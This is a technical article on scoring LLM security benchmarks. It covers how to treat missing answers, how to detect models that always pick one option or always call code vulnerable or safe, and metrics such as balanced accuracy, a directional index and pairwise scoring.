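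Such extremes are implausible, as the study points out, because all the missing answers would have to shift the result in the same direction. Bounds are therefore a strict test of a small difference between two models. If the difference holds across the bounds, missing answers cannot explain it. Otherwise, the tester can narrow the bounds only by recovering some of the answers or by making an explicit assumption about them.

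### Missing values in numerical scores

The severity tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench measure the average deviation between the model's severity score and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 10. If a response has no readable rating string, or vector, its deviation can't be calculated, so the tester must either leave the response out or assign it a deviation.

Leaving out missing answers can make a broken run look competitive. On CTIBench's version of the task, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 both have an average deviation of 1.38 under the original procedure. Gemma-4's average comes from at most 7 of its 1,000 responses, while up to 810 of Qwen3.6's responses contained a vector.

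AthenaBench turns the average deviation, D, into a percentage:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − D/7.7)

Its released program also leaves out responses without a readable vector, which affected nine of the ten models in the audit. Berriche and colleagues re-scored the same responses, giving each missing vector a deviation of 10, the full length of the scale. Scores fell by a median of 55.9 points among the affected models. Gemma-4 fell furthest, from 85.4% to 0.0%, but scored 87.8% in the repaired run.

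Assigning a missing vector a deviation of 10 lowers the score more than giving that question zero points, because the formula already reaches zero at an average deviation of 7.7. Suppose a model's readable vectors deviate by 1.12 on average, which corresponds to Gemma-4's 85.4%, and half its vectors are missing. Giving the missing half zero points would result in a score of 42.7%. Assigning them a deviation of 10 gives D = 0.5 × 1.12 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.56 and a score of about 28%. With 77% missing, the score would be zero, however good the rest of the vectors were.

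In most cases no answer could deviate by 10. If the true severity is 7.5, the worst possible answer is 0, which deviates by 7.5. A tester who wants a strict lower bound can assign each missing answer the largest deviation possible for that question, which is the larger of the true score and 10 minus the true score. A deviation of zero gives the upper bound. For something like chance credit, the tester could use the deviation of a simple baseline that gives every vulnerability the same typical severity. The tester should state the assigned value, because a reader cannot work it out from the average.

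### Failures on the tester's side

Testers should try to fix failures on their own side before applying any of these policies. If a server rejects 40 of 1,000 requests because the tester sent them too quickly, the rejections contain no information about the model. If the model answers 720 of the other 960 questions correctly, counting the rejected requests as wrong gives an accuracy of 72.0%, and dropping them gives 75.0%. Resending them takes little effort and avoids having to choose between the two methods.

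Berriche and colleagues apply this distinction to grading. If the call to the grading model fails, their program removes the question from both the numerator and the denominator. Such a failure is a measurement fault, and the tested model may have answered correctly. If the tested model returns an empty answer, the question stays in and counts as wrong. The model produced that output, and removing the question would inflate its accuracy. Counting an empty answer as wrong is fair as long as the tester's settings did not cause it. None of the audit's 486,620 grading calls failed.

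Some studies merge the two kinds of failure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, uses the same code for responses lost to a service error and those stopped by a content filter, and scores both as incorrect. It reports how often the code occurs for each model, but a reader can't tell service errors from blocks, which a user might well encounter again. By contrast, AusClinBench's list of missing results separates six unreadable replies from three timeouts and one request that exceeded a rate limit.

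Retrying is appropriate when a request fails but risky when an answer is unreadable. If the tester samples responses at random and retries only the unreadable ones, models that produce more of them get more attempts. A model that gives a readable answer 80% of the time would reach 96% coverage after one retry, which would hide most of its unreliability. *AusClinBench* therefore reports unreadable replies without retrying. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, first reparsed its stored responses with more tolerant patterns, then queried three models again. The new queries recovered no answers.

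Timeouts are harder to classify, because a model may run out of time on the questions that need the longest reasoning, and dropping those questions would make the test easier. The tester should repeat them with a longer limit. If they still time out, it is safer to keep them in the denominator and disclose the limit than to exclude them as random failures.

### Choosing a policy

The following order of steps works for most security tests:

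1. Retry every evaluator-side failure. If some can't be recovered, leave them out of n, state how many there were, and check that they don't cluster in one type of question.
2. Repair faulty prompts, settings and extractors before choosing a denominator. If most answers are still missing, report the ability as not measured. AusClinBench left one model off its ranking because the service had rejected every request, and another because 67 of its 284 replies were empty.
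3. Use c/n as the main figure for a comparison between models, with coverage beside it, and apply the same rule to every model and task. Use c/v as the main figure only when the question is how far to trust the answers a model does give, for instance if a person will handle every case the model leaves open. Treat refusals and abstentions according to the purpose of the test.
4. Use chance credit only when the test asks whether a model does better than guessing, and publish c/n as well.
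5. Before ranking two models, calculate the bounds for both. If the lower bound of one is above the upper bound of the other, missing answers cannot have caused the difference. If the bounds overlap, recover more answers or leave the two models unranked.

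## Testing whether a model always picks the same option

A model that answers A to every question passes every check for missing answers, because each response is valid, coverage is 100%, and c/n equals c/v. Its accuracy is the share of questions whose correct answer is A.

### What a constant answer scores

A model that always picks the same letter scores about 25% on CyberMetric, where the correct answers are spread evenly across the options. It would score much less on SecEval, because 927 of the 2,189 questions have several correct options and a single letter gets no credit on those. If the correct answers to the other 1,262 are evenly spread, the model would get about 316 questions right, or 14.4% of the test.

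A constant answer can also score above chance when the correct answers are unevenly distributed among the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the four options for about 8,000 Ukrainian legal questions, without the question text. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%. The correct answer was A on 29.0% of the questions, B on 24.5%, C on 24.1% and D on 22.3%, so always choosing A would have scored 29.0%.

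The study also calculates the accuracy a model would get from its letter preferences alone. For each letter, it multiplies the letter's share of the model's answers by its share of the answer key, then adds the four products. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is 28.7%, within half a percentage point of its actual score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose D on 42% of the questions. Its letter preferences alone would give 23.8%, but it scored 32.0%, which suggests that it used clues in the wording of the options.

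Answer keys can become uneven when a language model writes the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and nearly all the models tested underused D. Developers can avoid this by shuffling the options before they release a benchmark.

### When only some of the answers are constant

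Suppose a model answers A on 40% of questions regardless of their content and gets 80% of the rest right. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four options, a quarter of the automatic As are correct by chance, so the model scores 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 80% = 58%. A mediocre model without this fault could get the same score.

The tester can detect the fault by grouping the questions by their correct letter and calculating the recall for each group, which is the share of its questions that the model gets right. When the correct answer is A, the automatic As are all correct, so recall is 40% + 0.6 × 80% = 88%. For B, C and D, recall is only 0.6 × 80% = 48%.

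*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes the standard deviation of these recalls as a measure of preference. In the example, the four recalls average 58% and differ from it by 30, −10, −10 and −10 points, so the standard deviation is √((30² + 3 × 10²)/4), or about 17 points. It would be close to zero for a model without a preference and 43 points for one that always gives the same letter.

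Unlike accuracy, recall doesn't depend on how often each letter is correct. If the correct answer were A on 40% of the questions, the example model's accuracy would be 64%, and if it were A on only 10%, its accuracy would be 52%. The recalls would be 88% and 48% in both cases.

In a small test, recall differs somewhat between answer letters by chance. MMLU computer security, for example, has 100 questions, so each of the four letters is correct about 25 times if the correct answers are spread evenly. For a model with 60% accuracy and no preference for any letter, the standard deviation of the four recalls would average about 8 points. With 2,500 questions, as in CTIBench's multiple-choice task, it would average below 2 points.

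### Four tests in order of use

Before running any of these tests, the tester should check that the answer extractor doesn't record "A" whenever a model's response repeats the list of options. The table shows the results to expect from a model that chooses by content and from two kinds of constant answer.

| Test | Extra runs | Chooses by content | Always the letter A | Always the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
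| Compare the answer counts with the key | None | Similar recall for every letter | Every answer is A | Every answer is A |
| Shuffle the option texts | One | Same text, new letter | Still A | Still A |
| Put the right answer in each position | Four | Four similar scores | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Shuffle the labels | One or more | Same text | The option labelled A, wherever it is | The first option, whatever its label |

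The first test uses only stored responses. A skewed answer count has to be compared with the key, because a perfect model's answers are exactly as skewed as the key. For example, the system described in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions from scientific papers, chose D on 22 of 50 questions. Its developers saw a preference because they assumed that the key was nearly even. But the system answered 42 of the 50 questions (84%) correctly, so at most 8 of its 22 Ds were wrong, and the key contained at least 14 Ds. Much of the apparent preference may therefore have come from the key.

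Even if a model picks D much more often than D is correct, the cause may be that the wrong options at D were the most plausible ones. Shuffling the options tests this explanation, because the model should then still pick those options when they move to other letters.

To shuffle the options, the tester keeps the labels A to D in place, moves the option texts between them and asks every question again. The tester then checks how often the model chose the same text both times, because accuracy can stay the same even if the model strongly prefers one label. The example model would score about 58% again as long as the correct answers were still spread evenly across the labels. If it defaulted to A on the same questions both times, about 15% of all its answers would change, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

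*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares the original and shuffled runs with McNemar's test, which checks whether more answers became right than became wrong. That test would miss the example model's preference because the two kinds of change cancel out. The study also compares the letter counts with an even distribution. This would detect the preference, but it is valid only if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

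Shuffling the answer options breaks some questions. An option such as "Both A and B" refers to other options by letter, and "All of the above" makes sense only as the last option. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, edited such questions by hand in three subjects before shuffling the options.

On a four-option test, putting the right answer in each position in turn takes four runs. The example model would score 88% with every right answer at A and 48% with them all at any other position. The 40-point gap equals the share of questions on which it answers A automatically. The four runs use the same questions in every position. Recall by option estimates the gap from a single run, but it compares different questions, and those with the answer A may be easier than the others.

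None of these three tests distinguishes a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, because A always comes first. To tell them apart, the tester can label the options C, A, D, B from top to bottom. A model that prefers the letter A then picks the second option, while a model that prefers the first position picks C. The unusual order can make the test harder. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9% when Zheng and colleagues shuffled its labels. Most testers can skip this step, because both preferences distort the score in the same way. It matters mainly to someone who wants to remove the preference by changing the labels.

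### Early findings and the dispute over causes

Constant answers were common among small open models in 2023. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) tested 26 of them on 885 statements, including facts, misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The options were always A for yes, B for no, C for unsure and D for "prefer not to answer". Half of the models chose A all or nearly all of the time, although "yes" was correct for only about 5% of the statements.

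The researchers then shuffled the options to find out whether these 13 models preferred the letter A or the answer "yes". Eleven of them kept choosing A whatever it stood for. When the researchers compared letter probabilities instead of reading the generated text, 17 of the 26 models chose mostly A. Forcing a choice may have caused much of this preference. In 17 models, the four letters together had a probability of practically zero, and 15 of those models gave the same letter almost every time.

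Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, some of them much larger, and found weaker preferences. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across the options, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. This preference was enough to put Llama-30B 3 points ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo when every correct answer was at A, although it was 14 points behind on the original MMLU questions.

To find out why models prefer certain options, Zheng and colleagues changed the option labels. Shuffling the labels lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's standard deviation of recalls only from 5.5 to 5.1 points, but removing them lowered it to 1.0. They concluded that models mainly prefer particular letters rather than positions. However, Llama-30B and some other models kept a pronounced preference without labels.

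Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the label-shuffling test on 11 models, but the results varied so much that they considered the test inconclusive. The models still showed preferences when rare symbols replaced the letters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, says it is still contested whether models prefer a letter or a position. The cause probably differs between models, so a tester should check it for each one.

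A tester also cannot predict the preferred option from the model's family. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B did best when the right answers were at A (66.4%, against 23.4% at D), its chat version when they were at B, and the larger Llama-2-13B when they were at C.

### Measurements on recent models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer in each of the four positions across all of MMLU. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions with extended reasoning switched off. The prompts asked for either a letter alone or step-by-step reasoning first, and included either five solved examples or none.

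| Model | Letter only | Letter only, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model had by far the largest gap, but size did not reliably predict the gap among the other models. For example, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B when the prompt asked for only a letter. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models have smaller preferences. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and the researchers describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune.

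Solved examples can create a preference as well as reduce one. Qwen3-1.7B's gap rose from 15 to 57 points with five examples, possibly because the examples' correct answers were unevenly spread over the letters. Testers who use solved examples should therefore check which letters are the correct answers.

The gap also depends on the language of the questions. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese. A tester can't assume that a model with a small gap in English will also have a small one on SecBench, where most of the public multiple-choice questions are in Chinese.

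Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, ran the same four-position test on questions from teacher exams. Some models did worse when the right answer was at D. Other studies found different patterns. In *SCOPE* (2025), for example, ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

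Easy questions can hide a model's preference for one letter, because a model that can answer correctly is less likely to default to that letter. In the legal test without question text, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time, although its gap on MMLU was never more than about 8 points. Letter preferences may therefore matter more on difficult security tests than on MMLU.

No recent security study appears to document a model choosing the same letter for every question. This behavior is not among the 15 recurring faults that Berriche and colleagues found in their audit of ten models. The 92% figure for Llama 3.1 8B comes from legal questions that the model couldn't see, so it isn't evidence of how often the model would choose A on a normal security test.

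### Choosing between two versions of a function

*TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026), a recent security benchmark, reports scores that a constant answer could explain. It tested 14 models on pairs of code snippets, where each pair contains the same function before and after a security fix. The model answers A or B, and its score is the share of pairs for which it chose the secure version. The benchmark uses 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java, and places the secure version at A or B at random.

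Randomly ordering the secure and vulnerable code prevents a preference for one letter from favouring either, but it doesn't remove the preference. When a model picks a letter regardless of the code, it has an even chance of being right, which moves its score towards 0.5. A model that answers A regardless of the code on 40% of pairs and judges 80% of the rest correctly would score 0.68. Codestral 2508 scored 0.680 on C and C++, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it has such a preference or judges every pair and is right about two thirds of the time.

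Mistral Large 2512 scored 0.480 on C and C++ and 0.488 on Java. Damie and colleagues compare the first score with random guessing, but always answering A or always B would give a similar result. The prompt may also explain the result, since it asked which version the model preferred without mentioning security.

When a second prompt asked for the more secure version, the same model scored 0.548 and 0.588. The rise on Java means at least 50 of its 500 answers changed. If the snippets were in the same order both times, the model can't have always picked the same letter under both prompts, but it could have done so under the first. The paper doesn't report how often each model answered A and B. Those counts, together with separate scores for pairs with the secure version at A and at B, would show whether it did, without new runs.

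### One letter where several are correct

A model can also default to choosing a fixed number of options, rather than a particular letter. SecEval has 927 questions with several correct options. Single-letter answers to these questions all scored zero and may be an example of this default. The table shows how often six of the audited models gave such answers.

| Model | Single letter, as a share of the 927 questions | As a share of the whole test |
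|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3 | 23.7% | 10.0% |
| Foundation-Sec | 26.4% | 11.2% |
| Primus-Merged | 31.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemma-4 | 33.0% | 14.0% |

The last column shows how many points each model lost through single-letter answers. Gemma-4 lost almost 10 points more than Qwen3.6. A model that gave only one letter per question could score at most 57.7% on SecEval, even if it knew every answer.

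Partial credit would recover some of the loss. Under the Jaccard score, a single letter earns at most half credit on these questions, so Gemma-4 could regain at most 7 percentage points. Even full credit for all its single-letter answers would have raised its original score only from 9.5% to 23.5%. It reached 78.3% under the audit's common procedure, so other faults in the original procedure lowered its score much more.

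A single-letter answer may also mean that the model identified only one of the correct options. To tell this apart from a default, the tester can state in the prompt that one or more options may be correct and see whether the number of letters per answer rises. Asking about each option separately takes more queries but gives a clearer result, because the model can't stop after the first correct option.

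Letter preferences can also affect select-all-that-apply questions. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) shuffled the options in such questions and found that all three models tested did worse. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of exactly correct answers fell by 24 points. The paper suggests that models have learned to rely on the usual order of the options.

### Averaging over option orders

A tester who uses several option orders can average the scores from the separate runs or combine the model's answers to each question into one answer. The two methods affect the score differently.

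Averaging the scores removes the influence of an uneven key, but the model's preference still lowers its accuracy. The example model's scores of 88%, 48%, 48% and 48% average 58%, the same as a single run with an even key. Lelièvre and colleagues used a roughly balanced key and likewise found that the average over four positions was very close to the ordinary score.

Combining a model's answers across different option orders can raise its score. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four runs are enough to put each text at each letter once. The tester then takes a vote or averages the probabilities that the model gave to each text. Zheng and colleagues also developed PriDe, a method that needs less computation. It estimates the letter preference from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and corrects the answers to the rest, but it requires the model's probabilities. For hosted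 models that return only text, *GYROval* describes reordering the options as the only workable remedy.

*PageRecall* asked each question with the options in three orders and took a majority vote, keeping the original answer if all three differed. Accuracy on its development questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but the gain came from only two changed answers. Voting can't help a model that always answers A, because the model picks a different text each time the options move.

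Voting across option orders hides the model's preference for one option, a fault that users will encounter. An analyst who pastes four possible causes of an alert into a chat window asks once, in one order. A score based on three or four orders describes a more expensive system than the analyst's, because it queries the model several times per question. But a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned about security has good reason to remove the preference, just as they would correct for a formatting fault.

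Voting therefore suits a test of knowledge or a product that votes in the same way. For other users, the average of the single-order scores is more realistic, and the score for each position shows how much the result depends on the order. An analyst who usually lists the correct cause last should expect 48% from the example model, not 58%.

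## Code judged always vulnerable or always safe

When a model classifies code as vulnerable or safe, a tester can look for signs of a constant answer by comparing the model's results on vulnerable code with its results on safe code. Shuffling the answer options won't expose one. The score of a constant answer depends on the measure used and on how much of the test code is vulnerable.

### Measures for two-way judgments

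A "positive" here is a verdict of "vulnerable". Each verdict has one of four outcomes:

- true positive (TP): the model flags vulnerable code
- false positive (FP): the model flags safe code
- true negative (TN): the model clears safe code
- false negative (FN): the model clears vulnerable code

Suppose a test set has 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, and a detector flags 60 of the vulnerable ones and 20 of the safe ones. That gives 60 true positives (TP), 40 false negatives (FN), 20 false positives (FP) and 80 true negatives (TN).

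| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/all samples | 70% |
| Recall | TP/(TP + FN) | 60% |
| Specificity | TN/(TN + FP) | 80% |
| Precision | TP/(TP + FP) | 75% |
| F1 | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity)/2 | 70% |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.41 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and ignores true negatives. The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the true labels.

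The next table shows what the two constant verdicts score when half, a twentieth or all of the samples are vulnerable.

| Share vulnerable | Verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always vulnerable | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 50% | Always safe | 50% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | Always vulnerable | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 | 50% |
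| 5% | Always safe | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | Always vulnerable | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | undefined |
| 100% | Always safe | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 | undefined |

On a balanced set, always answering "vulnerable" gets an F1 of 0.67, the same as the example detector, which has 70% accuracy there. When only 5% of the code is vulnerable, always answering "safe" gets 95% accuracy but finds no flaws. The example detector would still find 60% of the flaws, but its accuracy would be 79% because it would wrongly flag 20% of the safe functions.

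A model that calls all code vulnerable or all code safe gets a balanced accuracy of 50% whenever the test contains both kinds of code. Its Matthews correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero, though software often reports it as 0. Neither measure shows which of the two verdicts the model gave, so the tester needs recall and specificity separately.

### Nearly equal accuracy, opposite behaviour

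CWE-Trace, a Linux kernel test by Zibaeirad and Vieira, shows how much an accuracy figure can leave out. Its pairs of vulnerable and patched code contain 628 samples from vulnerabilities published up to 2024 and 206 from 2025. Eight unmodified models and 15 fine-tuned variants each judged every sample twice, once without help and once with a hint that named a type of weakness to check for.

These are the percentages of each kind of code in the historical samples that the unmodified models judged correctly. Missing verdicts count as wrong.

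| Model | Vulnerable, no hint | Vulnerable, hint | Safe, no hint | Safe, hint | Accuracy | Directional index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 96.1 | 98.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 50.0 | +94.8 |
| CodeLlama | 75.9 | 92.3 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 50.2 | +67.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 84.4 | 61.1 | 16.6 | 43.0 | 51.3 | +43.0 |
| Mistral | 88.2 | 20.1 | 10.5 | 73.9 | 48.2 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 18.8 | 14.3 | −26.9 |
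| StarCoder2 | 16.2 | 32.2 | 64.7 | 50.0 | 40.8 | −33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 68.2 | 72.6 | 49.7 | −41.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7 | 8.0 | 93.6 | 91.1 | 49.6 | −85.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini differ by 0.4 points in accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 flags nearly every function as vulnerable, while GPT-4.1-mini judges nearly every function safe and misses more than 90% of the flaws. Without a hint, the rates in the table give an F1 of about 0.66 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.10 for GPT-4.1-mini. This gap reflects how often each model flags code, since neither can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

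All eight are small or older models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The "DeepSeek-R1" in the table is a 7-billion-parameter version, about a hundredth the size of the full model.

### What the directional index measures

Zibaeirad and Vieira's directional index is recall minus specificity, in percentage points. In the table, it averages the two settings:

index = (V + V′)/2 − (S + S′)/2

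The index is (V + V′)/2 − (S + S′)/2, where V and S are the percentages of vulnerable and safe code that the model judges correctly without a hint, and V′ and S′ are the same percentages with a hint. For DeepSeek-R1, the index is (96.1 + 98.7)/2 − (4.5 + 0.7)/2 = 97.4 − 2.6 = +94.8. A model that always says "vulnerable" gets +100, and one that always says "safe" gets −100.

If half the samples are vulnerable and the model gives a verdict on each, the index depends only on how often the model flags code. It equals 100 × (2f − 1), where f is the share of samples flagged, so DeepSeek-R1's +94.8 means that it flagged 97.4% of them. The index doesn't show whether the flags were right, and a perfect model and a coin flip both get zero. Adding half the index to accuracy gives the recall, and subtracting it from accuracy gives the specificity.

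Averaging a model's index across prompts with and without a hint can hide opposite biases. Mistral judged most code vulnerable without a hint, with an index of 88.2 − 10.5 = +77.7, and most code safe with one, with an index of 20.1 − 73.9 = −53.8. The average is +11.9, which would suggest little bias. On the 2025 samples, its indices of +59.2 and −67.9 average to −4.4. Testers should therefore report the index separately for each prompt.

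Missing verdicts also move the index towards zero. Of the 23 models and variants, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on Devign, a collection of labelled functions, has the historical index closest to zero (−3.7). It gave a verdict on only 4.1% of the samples. Missing verdicts counted as wrong, so it was scored wrong on almost all of both the vulnerable and the safe code, which makes it look unbiased.

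### Qwen3-4B's missing verdicts

Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 14.3%, far below the 50% it would have scored by calling every sample vulnerable or every sample safe. The main reason is that it gave a verdict on only 36.9% of the historical samples. Zibaeirad and Vieira treat the rest as abstentions and count them as errors.

They then fine-tuned the model on five datasets of vulnerable and safe code, producing five variants. Average accuracy rose about 32 points, from 14.3% to 46.1%. One can estimate how much of that gain came from answering more often by giving every missing verdict half a point, the expected score of a coin flip, both before and after fine-tuning. The last column below applies this method to the published figures and does not appear in the paper.

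| Version of Qwen3-4B | Verdicts given | Accuracy | With coin flips for missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.9% | 14.3% | 45.9% |
| Fine-tuned on MegaVul | 80.3% | 41.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 91.6% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned on VDISC | 91.8% | 46.4% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuned on Devign | 93.8% | 46.6% | 49.7% |
| Fine-tuned on LineVul | 96.3% | 49.7% | 51.6% |
| Average of the five | 90.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |

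About 5 of the 32 points remain, which only brings the model up to chance. The original was right on 39% of the samples it did judge, and the variants were right on about 51%. Zibaeirad and Vieira similarly conclude that the gain came from producing verdicts rather than learning to recognise flaws.

### Whether the bias belongs to the model

Zibaeirad and Vieira argue that each model has a stable bias, so the choice of model determines how it will fail. Their results on the 2025 samples support this for the most extreme models, DeepSeek-R1 (with a bias of +90.8) and GPT-4.1-mini (−89.3). Training data for most of the models ends before 2025, so memorization of the published flaws is unlikely to explain these biases.

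The paper's table doesn't support its further conclusion that this bias outweighs the effect of fine-tuning. Llama 3.1's bias went from −41.4 to +86.3 after training on VDISC and to −92.4 after training on PrimeVul, while its accuracy stayed just below 50% both times. Fine-tuning evidently could reverse the bias, though it didn't improve the model's judgment. The comparison for DeepSeek-R1 is unclear because the paper lists the unmodified model at 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one at 32 billion.

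Other studies also suggest that the bias depends on the test. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time leaned towards "no vulnerability" on real-world code. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of the vulnerable kernel code without a hint, but 75.6% of the vulnerable functions in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). The change could have come from the different code or from the prompt, which asked the model to explain where the vulnerability was before classifying the function.

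### Tests that a constant verdict would win

The study by Lira and colleagues contains only vulnerable functions. Precision is therefore 100% by construction, accuracy equals recall, and a model that always says "vulnerable" would get a perfect score. These are the results when the models saw only the function itself:

| Model | Flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 402 of 408 | 98.5% | 0.993 |
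| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 440 of 451 | 97.6% | 0.988 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 401 of 442 | 90.7% | 0.951 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 341 of 451 | 75.6% | 0.861 |
| Always vulnerable | 451 of 451 | 100% | 1.000 |

Lira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure false alarms but still rank the models by these figures. They also excluded responses in the wrong format, which probably explains why the totals differ. If Gemini's 43 missing functions were counted as misses, its accuracy would fall to 89.1%, well below Claude Haiku's.

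One of their main findings is that more context can make detection worse. On the 237 functions tested both ways, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 54.0% when the prompt included the other functions that the code calls. But a model that became less likely to call any code vulnerable would show the same fall. If its false alarm rate dropped by even more, the extra context made it a better detector, but measuring that rate requires safe samples.

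The models' explanations are better evidence that they did more than flag every function as vulnerable. A reviewer judged that Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly identified the type, location and cause of the flaw in 243 of 251 functions. This result does not show whether the model would also have flagged safe code.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, reports that Gemini 3 Flash flagged 68.7% of a mixed set of samples as vulnerable. The study's figures for its own model imply that about half of the set was vulnerable. Gemini must therefore have flagged more than a third of the safe samples, even if it caught every vulnerable one.

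On a balanced set, always answering "vulnerable" gives an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 50%. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. When the models saw only the function and the researchers scored only the verdict, most models had an F1 between 0.5 and 0.6, below that of the constant answer, but an accuracy between 50% and 55%, slightly above it. Their F1 was lower because they flagged less code as vulnerable, so it doesn't show that they were worse than a constant answer.

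### Why a model may flag patched code

Li and colleagues argue that such tests underestimate models by hiding the rest of the program. In one example, a patched function requests memory through a helper called erealloc and then uses the result. GPT-4o flagged the function because a failed request could return a null pointer. erealloc actually ends the program on failure, but the excerpt didn't show this. A human reviewer given the same excerpt might well have flagged it too.

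The remedy was to supply the relevant surrounding code and have GPT-4o check each of the model's explanations. A flag on vulnerable code counts as correct only if the explanation identifies the real flaw. Under the lenient version, a flag on patched code counts as a false alarm only if the explanation refers to the flaw that the patch fixed. Under the strict version, a model that flags an unrelated problem in patched code is told to ignore it and look again.

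Under the strict rule, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and an F1 of about 0.6. That F1 is still below 0.67, but the comparison no longer applies, because answering "vulnerable" without a correct explanation would score zero. The prompt also helped the models a lot by naming the correct type of weakness and marking the lines connected to it, which no one could do when searching for unknown flaws.

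### Scoring in pairs

Pairwise scoring gives a constant verdict no credit. The method comes from the PrimeVul benchmark, which contains functions before and after a security fix. A pair counts as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) writes the score as

pairwise accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1(vulnerable version flagged and patched version cleared)

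where N is the number of pairs and the term in the sum is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Besides a correct pair, there are three other outcomes: the model flags both versions, clears both, or reverses them by flagging only the patched one.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) applied this method to 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions and gave the models only the function. The table shows five of the models and, for comparison, the expected results of two simple strategies. All values except F1 are percentages of pairs.

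| Model or strategy | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
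| Coin flip | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always vulnerable | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

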